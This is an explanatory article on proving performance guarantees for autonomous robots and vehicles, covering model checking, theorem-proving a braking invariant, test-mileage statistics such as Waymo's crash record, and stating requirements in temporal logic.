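# Performance guarantees for autonomous systems, and why designers rarely use formal verification

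## What a performance guarantee is and how it can be proved

A performance guarantee is a statement, justified before an autonomous system goes into use, that the system will meet a stated criterion under stated assumptions, either always or with at least a stated probability. Formal verification is one way to justify such a statement. An engineer describes the system and its surroundings as a mathematical model, writes the requirement in a language precise enough for a machine to check, and shows by proof or exhaustive calculation that the model meets the requirement. Most designers of robots, vehicles and software agents do not use formal verification. Two common explanations are that designers lack the mathematics and that an uncertain environment makes a proof worth less than the effort. Looking at some short proofs makes both explanations easier to judge.

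### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a hospital wants a delivery robot to cross a corridor between two doors 15 metres apart, within a minute and without touching anyone. The robot is an autonomous system, which *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) describes as one that uses software to make decisions without the need for human control. Here, the software decides when to drive and when to wait. A software agent with no body can also be autonomous in this sense, but *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) keeps the term "autonomous robotic system" for machines with a physical presence.

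The performance criterion is the condition the robot must meet, which here is to get across within 60 seconds without contact. A specification states that criterion in a form a machine can check. Many specifications use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes one version, linear temporal logic. In this logic, "□ ¬contact" means that contact is absent at every moment of a run, and "◇ arrived" means that at some moment the robot has arrived.

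A model is a simplified mathematical description of the system. The environment model is the part that covers everything outside the program, such as the floor's grip, motor and sensor errors, and the movements of people. The simplest kind of model is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, one or more starting states, arrows from each state to the states that can follow it, and labels for the facts that hold in each state. A run is a path along the arrows.

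### Safety and liveness

Requirements on runs come in two basic kinds. A safety property rules out something bad, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both formally. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences, so a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair the violation. For example, a run violates the requirement that a robot never touch a person at the moment of first contact. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite beginning of a run. "Eventually crosses" is a liveness property because a robot that has waited at the door for an hour may still cross.

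"Crosses within a minute" is a safety property, though it looks like liveness, because if the robot hasn't reached the door after 60 seconds, nothing it does later can meet the requirement. Both halves of the hospital's requirement are therefore safety properties. Other requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, "stays in its lane until it arrives" forbids leaving the lane early and also requires the robot to arrive. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines one safety property and one liveness property.

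Safety and liveness need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A liveness proof needs some measure of the remaining work that keeps shrinking and cannot shrink for ever. Either property is easy to achieve alone. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) point out in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that a robot that never moves is perfectly safe, and one that heads for its goal ignoring all obstacles is perfectly live.

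### Model checking on five states

Model checking automatically searches a finite model for a state or run that breaks the specification. A model of the corridor needs only five states if each step lasts ten seconds. In the first version of the program, the robot waits at the door while its sensor detects someone in the corridor, and drives when the sensor detects nobody.

| State | Robot | People | Possible next states |
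|---|---|---|---|
| A | at the first door | someone in the corridor | A, B |
| B | at the first door | corridor empty | C, D |
| C | halfway across | nobody near | D, E |
| D | halfway across | in contact with the robot | D |
| E | at the far door | anywhere | E |

When a state has two possible next states, the designer cannot control which one follows. The person in state A, for example, may stay or leave, so the model allows both.

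The robot starts in A. The search first finds A and B, then C and D from B, then E from C. D and E lead to no new states, so the search ends with all five states on the list. D breaks the specification "□ ¬contact", and the model checker returns the path A, B, D as a counterexample. It shows that the corridor was empty when the sensor took its reading, but somebody stepped in before the robot had crossed.

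*Introduction to Model Checking* (Katoen, 2013) describes a small program with a similar fault. Three processes run concurrently on a number x. One adds 1 if x is below 200, one subtracts 1 if x is above 0, and one sets x to 0 if it equals 200. The property to check is that x always stays between 0 and 200. Each process looks harmless, but the property can fail when x is 200. The subtracting process can check that x is above 0, the resetting process can then set x to 0, and the subtraction that follows takes x to −1. A search finds this fault immediately, though few readers spot it.

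To repair the robot, the designer might fit a warning light at every entrance to the corridor and have the robot switch the lights on before driving. If the designer assumes that people obey the lights, the arrows from B and C to D disappear. A second search then reaches only A, B, C and E, so the model now satisfies the safety requirement, but only under this new assumption.

The repaired model still fails the liveness requirement "◇ arrived". The counterexample is the infinite run A, A, A, ..., in which somebody stands in the corridor forever. No robot could cross in that case, so the designer has to assume that people eventually leave. That assumption is too weak to prove the one-minute limit. Crossing takes two steps, so the robot arrives by the sixtieth second only if the corridor is empty by the fortieth. Mitsch and colleagues needed a similar assumption to prove that a robot can get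 through an intersection. They required the other vehicle to keep above a minimum speed, because otherwise it could stop in the intersection and stay there.

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis with a colleague in France, independently invented model checking in the early 1980s. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, credits the method's success partly to its ability to find bugs as well as confirm correctness, and Clarke remarks in it that some people use model checking only for the counterexamples. For one common temporal logic, the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula. But every added variable multiplies the number of states in the model, a problem called state-space explosion. Listing states one by one, as above, works for up to about a million states, and larger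 models need more compact representations.

### Proving that the robot stops before the wall

A real robot's position and speed vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states and no search can list them all. Theorem proving handles such systems by logical argument. The argument below is a one-dimensional version of one that Mitsch and colleagues carried out for curved paths in the plane, using the theorem prover KeYmaera.

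The robot drives straight towards a fixed wall. Let d be its distance from the wall, v its speed, b the deceleration that its brakes deliver and A its greatest acceleration. The control program makes a new decision at least once every ε seconds. A robot braking from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop and covers v²/(2b) metres on the way. At 1 metre per second, with brakes that deliver 1 metre per second squared, that is half a metre; at twice the speed it is two metres. The proposed invariant is that the robot always has more room than this:

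d > v²/(2b)

The robot starts at rest some way from the wall, so v is 0, d is positive and the invariant holds. We must then show that no permitted action can break it. Standing still changes neither v nor d. During braking, the distance d and the braking distance v²/(2b) both shrink at the rate v, so the difference between them stays constant.

Acceleration is the dangerous case, because the program may be unable to change its decision for another ε seconds. In that time the robot can cover vε + Aε²/2 metres and reach the speed v + Aε, from which it needs (v + Aε)²/(2b) metres to stop. Adding the two distances and collecting terms gives the condition the program must test before it accelerates:

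d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

If the test succeeds, the invariant still holds at the end of the interval. It also holds throughout the interval, because the distance to the wall only shrinks and the braking distance only grows. If the test fails, the program brakes. Every action preserves the invariant, however many decisions the robot makes. Because v²/(2b) is never negative, d is always greater than zero, so the robot never touches the wall. With A at 0.5 metres per second squared and ε at a tenth of a second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs about 0.65 metres of room before it may accelerate.

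The letters stand for any values, so one proof covers every robot of this kind. The proof assumes that the brakes always deliver at least b, the motor never exceeds A, the program never takes longer than ε, the measurements of distance and speed are exact, and the wall does not move.

To account for people moving, Mitsch and colleagues let obstacles move at up to a speed V. The required room then had to include the distance an obstacle can cover while the robot reacts and stops. For people walking at 1.5 metres per second, it grows from 0.65 to about 2.4 metres. Because no robot can prevent a person from walking into it, they also had to change the claim to what they call passive safety, meaning that no collision happens while the robot is moving. This is weaker than what the hospital asked for, a robot that touches nobody. The five-state model does not show this difference because it has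 no state in which somebody bumps into a robot parked at the door.

The same method works for the time limit. For a straight, empty lane, Mitsch and colleagues proved that the robot stops in its target zone by a deadline, provided the deadline exceeds the total time needed to reach a chosen approach speed, cover the distance at that speed and brake, plus one reaction time. For the corridor, with an approach speed of 1 metre per second, this comes to 2 + 15 + 1 + 0.1, or 18.1 seconds, which fits within the two ten-second steps of the five-state model. They proved both that every run meets the deadline and that at least one such run exists. The existence proof is needed because a model with contradictory assumptions has no runs, which makes any claim about "every run" trivially true.

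### Every run, or a stated share of runs

The braking proof gives a deductive guarantee, which means the claim holds in every run of the model. A probabilistic guarantee means the claim holds with at least a stated probability. To get one, the designer attaches probabilities to the model's arrows.

Suppose that whenever someone is in the corridor, there is an even chance that it will be empty ten seconds later. In the repaired model, the robot misses its deadline only if the corridor stays occupied through four steps in a row, which has a probability of (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. The robot therefore crosses within a minute with probability 15/16, or about 94 per cent. If the chance of the corridor emptying is one in three, the figure falls to about 80 per cent. The deductive version guaranteed only that the robot arrives in time if the corridor clears in time. The probabilistic version also gives the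 probability that the corridor clears in time, but someone has to measure how likely it is to empty at each step.

In *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the software researcher Emil Vassev holds that probabilistic guarantees give less confidence than deductive ones but can cover more complex properties. The hospital does have less confidence, because it must expect some late deliveries, but the figure of 15/16 follows from the model as strictly as the braking distance does. Vassev also suggests that formal methods, properly used, may help to build a system with "up to 99% safety guarantee". He calls this figure an intuition, and no model or calculation supports it, so it is not a probabilistic guarantee in the sense used here.

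The two kinds can also be combined. If the brakes deliver b on all but one stop in ten thousand, the braking proof still holds for the stops where they deliver it. Mitsch and colleagues note that using a bound that holds only with some probability makes safety probable rather than guaranteed.

### How testing and simulation differ

An engineer can test the real robot in a real corridor, or run its program in simulation against a model of the corridor, which is cheaper and allows far more runs. Either way, the engineer sees only a sample of the possible crossings. A robot that touches someone once in a thousand crossings, on average, has about a 37 per cent chance of completing a thousand test crossings without touching anyone.

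Sampling is worst at finding faults that arise only in an unusual combination of circumstances. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving vehicle with three components: a planner that draws the path, a steering controller that limits how fast the wheels turn at low speed, and a safety system that brakes when the vehicle strays from its path near an obstacle. On a sharp turn beside a concrete barrier, the slow-moving vehicle could not steer quickly enough and drifted towards the barrier. The safety system then braked, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit. Although each component worked as designed, the vehicle could end up stopping and starting in the middle of an intersection.

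Even crude simulation is good at finding ordinary faults. Luckcuck cites a robot field test that found 33 bugs, and a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one of them. But only physical testing runs the robot in its real environment. A proof covers every run of the model but doesn't show whether the model resembles that environment.

### What no method can decide

No single method can decide every property of every program. The argument dates from Alan Turing's work in 1936. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a given program would eventually stop on a given input. A programmer could then write a second program that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite, looping forever if the checker answers yes and stopping if it answers no. When the second program is given its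 own text, the checker's answer about it is always wrong, so no such checker can exist. The same limit applies to software that controls robots. Suppose the software runs an arbitrary computation and, if the computation ever finishes, drives the robot into the nearest person. A method that could decide "never touches a person" for all control software could also decide whether any computation stops, so that method cannot exist either.

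This rules out a universal method, but many limited ones are still possible. A finite model is always decidable in principle, because the search runs out of new states, as it did after five in the corridor. Clarke and Lerda's *Model Checking* surveys how the technique spread from finite systems to systems with unbounded state spaces, for properties that can be checked finitely. Choosing the description carefully also helps. Mitsch and colleagues needed sines and cosines for their curved paths, which would have led to undecidable arithmetic, so they replaced them with extra variables governed by differential equations. An automatic prover may run forever on a hard question, but Mitsch and colleagues proved both safety and liveness for a robot with infinitely many states. Vassev therefore goes too far in saying that deductive guarantees are available only for simple safety properties because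 the proofs often do not terminate.

### Criterion, model and calculation

Any guarantee depends on a criterion, a model and a calculation, and a fault in one can invalidate it even if the other two are sound. The calculation is the easiest to get right. A small trusted program can check every step of a theorem prover's proof, and a model checker covers every state of a finite model. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Luckcuck describes it with a question taken from the software engineer Barry Boehm, "Am I building the product right?"

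The criterion and the model need a different check, called validation. Validating the criterion means asking Boehm's question, "Am I building the right product?" Here, the hospital would have to say whether it minds a visitor walking into a stationary robot. Validating the model means comparing its predictions with what the real robot does. If a freshly polished floor halves the braking force, the braking proof remains correct, but a robot that starts to brake half a metre from the wall at 1 metre per second hits it at about 0.7 metres per second. A runtime monitor, a small program that checks the assumptions during operation, could detect the weak braking and reduce the robot's speed, provided it does so before the robot needs the extra stopping distance.

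## Deciding whether a system needs a guarantee before it is used

A runtime monitor can make an advance guarantee unnecessary when somebody can act on its alarm. If the hospital's robot detects that its brakes are weak, it can stop, and a porter can carry the delivery. The case for advance guarantees comes largely from work on robots that have no such fallback.

### A search with one attempt

*Getting it Right the First Time*, a 2012 paper by Arkin, Lyons and colleagues for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes a hypothetical attack in which terrorists have created a bird flu virus that spreads easily between people and plan to release it at a New Year's celebration with about a million guests. The authorities know that the virus is probably in the basement of a certain building, but not which room it is in. A team of robots has to drive up a ramp to the loading dock, enter the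 basement through a double door and search each room along the hallway. A robot that finds the virus reports its location to an operator and waits for instructions.

In *Establishing A-Priori Performance Guarantees for Robot Missions that include Localization Software*, Lyons, Arkin and colleagues (2017) argue that designers must establish a system's performance before it is used when the mission gets only one attempt, failure would be grave, no supervisor could intervene quickly enough, and nobody could safely switch the robot off. They accept that monitoring works well where a supervisor can intervene or can disable the system without consequence, but otherwise nobody can act on a warning in time. Their examples are weapons searches, where there is "no tolerance for mistakes", explosives disposal, and health monitors that intervene to save a patient's life.

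The first premise is true only of the mission, since designers can rehearse with the robot in other basements. Arkin and colleagues did so on a small scale, sending a robot up the ramp of their own laboratory building and along the hallway to a red container with a biohazard sign. But a rehearsal is informative only as far as the rehearsal building resembles the real one. A robot that succeeds in 95 basements out of 100 may still fail in one with a flooded floor. Arkin and colleagues therefore want a prediction for one mission in one environment, rather than an average over many.

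Keeping the robots out of the building is also dangerous, so the gravity of failure is a weaker reason to require a guarantee than it seems. Suppose an analysis gives the robots an 80 per cent chance of finding the virus in time, and a human team 60 per cent. That success rate would be unacceptable for a lift, but the commander should still send the robots because they are more likely to succeed than the human team. A guarantee is worth obtaining when it could change a decision, such as whether to send robots or people, or which program to load. Arkin and colleagues intend designers to revise the program and repeat the analysis until the predicted performance is acceptable.

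Whether a robot works without a supervisor is partly a design choice. In the bird flu scenario, the robot searches alone but leaves the decision about what to do with the virus to its operator. The robots that soldiers used against roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan had no significant autonomy. Arkin and colleagues want more autonomy because of the danger to people and the need for a rapid response. A designer who keeps a person in charge of the most serious decisions needs a guarantee only for what the robot does alone.

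Whether it is safe to switch a system off depends on what the system is doing. If a robot stops in a hallway, it harms nobody directly but has less time to finish its task. Stopping halfway through disarming a bomb, however, may leave the bomb more dangerous than before. The table gives a rough comparison of six kinds of system.

| System | Only one attempt? | Grave failure? | Supervisor absent or too slow? | Unsafe to stop? |
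|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot disarming a bomb on its own | Yes, for each bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes, once it has begun |
| Robot searching for a biological weapon | Yes | Yes | Until it finds something | If time is short |
| Health monitor that treats emergencies itself | Often, for each patient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless taxi | No | Yes | In a sudden emergency | Sometimes |
| Surgical robot guided by a surgeon | No | Yes | Sometimes | Usually not |
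| Hospital delivery robot | No | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

Only the bomb robot clearly meets all four conditions. The hospital robot meets none of them in ordinary use, so its owners could reasonably rely on testing and a monitor. The taxi is the hardest to classify. Its remote staff can send it information on request, but they cannot brake for a child who runs into the road. Stopping is usually safe, though not in the fast lane of a busy road. However, the taxi makes many trips, and each one adds evidence about how well it drives.

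Having only one attempt is therefore an extreme case of having too few trials to show that failures are rare enough.

### How many clean runs testing takes

Suppose that each run of a system fails with the same unknown probability p, and that runs do not affect one another. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean record is unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against large values of p. By the usual convention, testers rule out every value of p that would have given such a record less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

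(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n test runs without failing, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 40 clean runs the exact bound is 7.2 per cent, so a robot with a perfect record over 40 missions may still fail in up to about 7 per cent of future missions. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim then takes about 4,700 runs. If the engineers change the program because of the failure, they strictly have to start counting again.

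Testing 3,000 runs is practical for the hospital, since they take 50 hours at a minute per crossing. But a robot that crosses the corridor 200 times a day and touches someone once in 1,000 crossings will touch someone about every five days. If the hospital wants no more than one contact in a million crossings, the test takes three million crossings without contact, or nearly six years of driving day and night. The bound also assumes that the test runs resemble the real ones, so 3,000 crossings at night would be weak evidence of how often the robot touches people during visiting hours.

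Road deaths are so rare that autonomous vehicles would have to drive very far to demonstrate their reliability. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, the same figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from the study. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

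Even then, the test would show only that the cars are probably no worse than people. Measuring their death rate to within 20 per cent, again with 95 per cent confidence, requires observing about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty of a count of N rare events is about 1.96/√N. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock calculate that some comparisons would require hundreds of billions of miles. They conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety, at least for deaths and injuries.

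Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA had made a similar argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, a test would have to run for three billion hours without failure, which is about 340,000 years for one computer and 340 years for a thousand. Having separate teams write several versions of the program, and letting the versions vote, does not solve the problem. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and confirming that the failures are independent would take as long as testing for the original target.

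This does not show that a proof can supply the missing number. The braking proof in the previous section assumes that the brakes always deliver a certain deceleration. The evidence for that comes from tests, and the same bound applies to them. Showing that the brakes fall short on fewer than one stop in 10,000 takes 30,000 stops with no shortfall. But the proof lets engineers test the brakes separately. A test rig that makes one stop every ten seconds finishes in three and a half days, whereas nobody can stage 30,000 weapons searches.

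### What driverless fleets have shown since

Kalra and Paddock wrote when fleets were small. Ten years later, one fleet has nearly reached their figure of 275 million miles with a good record, and this is the strongest argument against demanding proofs in advance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer causing a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of about 58).

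An independent study found a smaller difference in the same direction. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. In those years companies had to report even trivial contacts, whereas people often don't report minor crashes. The researchers therefore read every crash description and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 60 to 75 per cent.

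Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, though the Austin figure rests on only two crashes. Some of the reduction in injuries has little to do with driving skill, since nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes studied had nobody inside to be hurt. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, judges the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

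These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars have crashed less often than human drivers in the places where they have driven. There is still little evidence about deaths. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. As indirect evidence, it cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

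A good record also may not carry over to new locations or other companies, as Teoh and colleagues warn about their own results. They counted 41 comparable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, a former competitor, but could not calculate a rate because other companies publish little or no mileage data. Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

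Software updates raise the same difficulty within one company. Waymo's figures pool all its software releases, because splitting the miles between them would leave too few crashes to compare. The pooled record supports a new release only if the update has not introduced a new fault, which still has to be established. The human benchmark is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so if the count restarted with each release, showing that a release does better than human drivers would take about 14 million miles without a serious crash. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week could cover that distance in weeks, but it would expose other people on public roads to any new fault. Showing the same for deaths would again take hundreds of millions of miles.

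Even Waymo, the company with the best crash record, justifies its software before each release, though more by simulation, testing and judgement than by mathematical proof. It prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for public roads. Waymo (2026) also mentions a "formal safety review" before deployment, where "formal" refers to an official procedure, not to mathematical proof. Waymo uses the crash record only after release, to check whether the approval process works.

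Another argument for deploying early is that waiting leads to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study that compared releasing cars only slightly safer than people early with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early release prevented more harm. The argument is strong if the cars are slightly safer, but before the first release nobody has a crash record to show that. A company can, however, start small. According to Teoh and colleagues, Waymo drove only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, and 20.9 million in 2024. At the human crash rate, 74,000 miles would lead to about a third of one police-reported crash, and a car that crashed ten times as often would have had about three. A taxi company can limit the damage from a bad first release this way, but the team outside the basement can't, because its first real mission carries the full risk.

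### A fault in surgical software

Verification can also be worth doing for systems that get many attempts and have a person in charge, if it finds faults that tests miss. Kouskoulas, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Applying Mathematical Logic to Create Zero-Defect Software*, describe such a fault in a Johns Hopkins University software library for surgical robots. Researchers use the library with several machines, including the da Vinci. The library already had more than 1,100 automatic tests, which ran every night.

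The fault was in the part of the library that shares the robot's state, including the positions and speeds of its joints, between threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time. One thread writes new copies of the state into a ring of memory slots, overwriting the oldest copy once the ring is full, and other threads read them. The slots aren't locked, so a reader might copy one while the writer is halfway through changing it. Each slot therefore has a version number, which the writer raises on every round. A reader reads the number, copies the data and checks the number again. If it has changed, the reader discards the copy and retries.

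Kouskoulas and colleagues reduced about 2,000 lines of code to two short functions, one for the writer and one for a reader. They then described every change that the writer could make to the shared memory between two steps of a reader. To prove that readers never accept corrupted data, they first had to show that if a slot's version number is the same at two moments, its data are the same too. They tried to prove this by checking that every possible step preserves it, and found that it was false. The trouble arises in the following order:

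1. A reader chooses a slot and pauses while the writer goes round the ring.
2. The writer comes back to that slot, raises the version number and begins to overwrite the data.
3. The reader resumes, notes the new number and copies a mixture of new and old data.
4. The reader looks at the number again, finds it unchanged and accepts the mixture.

The robot's software could then combine the position of one joint with an earlier position of another, and so misjudge where the surgical instrument is. Ordinary tests often miss this fault because it occurs only when events in several threads happen in an exact order, which testers usually cannot control or repeat. The surgeon cannot see the fault either, so their supervision offers less protection here than it seems to.

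The repair added a check that the writer is not at the same slot, which the reader makes after noting the version number and before copying. With this change, Kouskoulas and colleagues proved the safety property that every copy a reader accepts is uncorrupted. They did not prove that the copy is recent or that a reader eventually succeeds instead of retrying forever (a liveness property), and the rest of the library remained unverified. They found the fault by reasoning about the code and report no case of it causing harm in use.

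A companion study, *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013), found no fault, but its proof gave confidence in the design of a controller for skull surgery. The surgeon and the robot hold the instrument together, and the robot must keep it from crossing a boundary that the surgeon sets before the operation. Kouskoulas and colleagues used KeYmaera, the theorem prover that Mitsch and colleagues used for their ground robots, to prove that a simplified version of the controller never lets the instrument cross a single flat boundary, whatever force the surgeon applies. A laptop checked the finished proof in 19 minutes. Two studies are too few to show how often verification finds a serious fault, but the first found one in software that engineers were already testing every night.

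### Building first or designing for safety

Designers who agree that a system must be safe may still disagree about when to start working on safety. Interviewing Emil Vassev for MIRI in 2014, Luke Muehlhauser described two cultures among AI researchers. Researchers in the first stress that formal methods can handle only limited systems, and they would build a working system by the usual methods and try to make it safe near the end. Those in the second think strong guarantees are generally possible only if designers plan for safety from the start. His impression was that most machine learning researchers belonged to the first culture, and people who work on safety-critical systems to the second.

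Vassev, who has worked on software for space missions, sees a place for both but leans towards the second. Vassev recommends that engineers first list the hazards and analyse how each could lead to an accident. They then work out what the system must be able to do to stay safe, and turn this into requirements. For example, a self-driving car's brakes could fail near pedestrians, so the engineers might require the car to switch off its engine when that happens. If they list the hazards early, they can still add a sensor to detect the brake failure, whereas adding it after the car is finished may require a redesign.

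The surgical library is a partial counterexample, since Kouskoulas and colleagues verified software that already existed and repaired it with one extra check. But they chose a small component with a clear task, and they say that scaling such proofs to large systems remains very difficult. Changing the corridor robot's program, by contrast, could not on its own stop people from stepping in front of it. The repair depended on warning lights at every entrance, a requirement that is easier to handle if designers discover it before the robot arrives.

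How much the extra effort improves safety is much less certain. Muehlhauser asked for an intuitive estimate and gave the hypothetical example of a space probe whose chance of success rises from 70 to 90 per cent with formal verification. Vassev replied with the intuitive figure of "up to 99%" quoted earlier, and credited it to early detection of flaws, better requirements and better test cases. Even at face value the figure is modest, because about 300 test runs without a failure would support the same claim. A delivery robot could complete that many runs in an afternoon, but a space agency cannot launch 300 probes as a test.

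## Stating the guarantee so that a machine can check it

Nobody could check Vassev's figure of 99 per cent, even by launching 300 probes, because it comes with no definition of "safe" and no time period. A machine-checkable guarantee needs a criterion that separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones. The level of detail in the criterion depends on how much can vary from run to run.

### From yes or no to a full distribution

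Lyons, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing Performance Guarantees for Multiagent, Real-Time Systems*, illustrate the ways to state a guarantee with a robot that drives repeatedly from a place A to a place B. They first assume that the motors carry out every command exactly, the sensors are always right and the ground is completely predictable. The robot then does the same thing every time, so a yes or no answer is all the designer needs. For example, the designer can ask whether the robot completes ten trips within an hour, or reads its radiation sensor at least ten times a second.

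If patches of rough ground slow the robot by different amounts on different runs, the answer to "does it always complete ten trips within an hour?" is "no" both for a robot that misses the deadline once in a million runs and for one that misses it every time. We could instead ask whether the expected time for ten trips, meaning the average over a very large number of runs, is under an hour. That question still has a yes or no answer, but the average hides the variation. Suppose one robot takes 20 minutes on half its runs and 80 minutes on the other half, while another always takes 55 minutes. The first has the better average, at 50 minutes, but misses the deadline half the time.

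The designer can instead ask for the probability that the robot completes ten trips within the hour. This probability is 50 per cent for one robot and 100 per cent for the other, so it distinguishes them, but it doesn't show how badly the failed runs go wrong. That matters more once the motors and sensors also make errors, because the robot may drift away from B or get stuck. Suppose success means finishing within 1 metre of B, and two robots have the following outcomes in every 100 runs.

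| Final distance from B | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 metre | 80 | 80 |
| 1 to 2 metres | 17 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 metres | 3 | 1 |
| More than 5 metres | 0 | 17 |

Both robots succeed 80 per cent of the time. When the first fails, it is usually close enough for its camera to see whatever is at B, whereas the second is usually stuck somewhere else. Only the full distribution, which gives the probability of every outcome, shows this difference.

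Someone still has to decide which distributions are acceptable. A simple way to do this is to set more than one threshold, such as finishing within 1 metre with probability at least 0.8 and within 5 metres with probability at least 0.99. The first robot meets both thresholds, but the second fails the stricter one.

A distribution of final positions also does not show how long the robot took, whether it hit anything on the way, or whether two robots would fail together. If a commander sends two robots of the second kind, at least one reaches B in 96 per cent of missions if they fail independently, but in only 80 per cent if whatever stops one, such as a flooded floor, also stops the other.

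### Two criteria in symbols

Let p(t) be the robot's position at time t, L its destination, r a tolerance and T the deadline. A criterion for reaching a place is

P( |p(t) − L| ≤ r for some t < T ) ≥ 0.8

In words, the robot comes within r of its destination at some moment before the deadline, with a probability of at least 80 per cent. The tolerance is there because a real robot practically never stops on an exact point. For two robots that must stay more than a distance s apart, the criterion is

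P( |p₁(t) − p₂(t)| > s for all t < T ) ≥ 0.8

This means that in at least 80 per cent of missions, the robots never come within s of each other before time T.

The phrases "for some" and "for all" belong inside the brackets. If a designer moves "for all" outside, the second criterion requires only that at each moment the robots have an 80 per cent chance of being far enough apart. Suppose they pass each other ten times, with an independent 20 per cent chance of coming too close each time. They meet the altered criterion, but they stay far enough apart for the whole mission in only 11 per cent of runs (0.8¹⁰). Moving "for some" outside makes the first criterion too strict. A robot that drives through its destination on every run, but at unpredictable times, would fail because there is no single moment when it is at its destination in 80 per cent of runs.

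### Temporal logic

The conditions inside the brackets concern the order and timing of events, which temporal logic can express. The corridor example used □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", which many authors write as G and F. Two other common operators are X, for "in the next state", and U, for "until".

| Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| □(low → ◇ docked) | Whenever the battery is low, the robot is docked then or later. |
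| ¬enter U permission | The robot stays out until it has permission, and permission eventually comes. |
| □◇ at_ward | The robot always comes back to the ward again. |
| ◇□ at_ward | From some moment on, the robot stays at the ward. |
| ◇[0,60] arrived | The robot arrives within 60 seconds. |

The last formula uses signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time windows and can compare measured quantities with numbers. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives the example □[t₁,t₂](x < 10), which means x stays below 10 from time t₁ to time t₂.

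Small changes to a formula can greatly alter its meaning. Without its □, the first formula becomes low → ◇ docked, which requires the robot to dock only if its battery is low at the first moment of the run. A robot that sets out with a full battery satisfies this formula even if the battery later runs flat in a corridor.

The requirement that a robot ring a bell exactly once is also easy to misstate. A correct formula is ◇ ring ∧ □(ring → X □ ¬ring), which requires the bell to ring at least once and stay silent after any ring. A designer might instead write ◇(ring ∧ X □ ¬ring), which requires only that at some moment the bell rings and never rings again. A robot that rings the bell fifty times and then stops also satisfies this second formula.

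### A car that must never injure a pedestrian

Some requirements are hard to write in any logic. In the MIRI interview, Muehlhauser presumed that nobody was close to formalising the requirement that a self-driving car never injure a pedestrian. He asked Vassev which requirements could stand in for it and still let the car drive normally. Vassev proposed listing the critical situations that can arise near pedestrians and specifying what the car must do in each.

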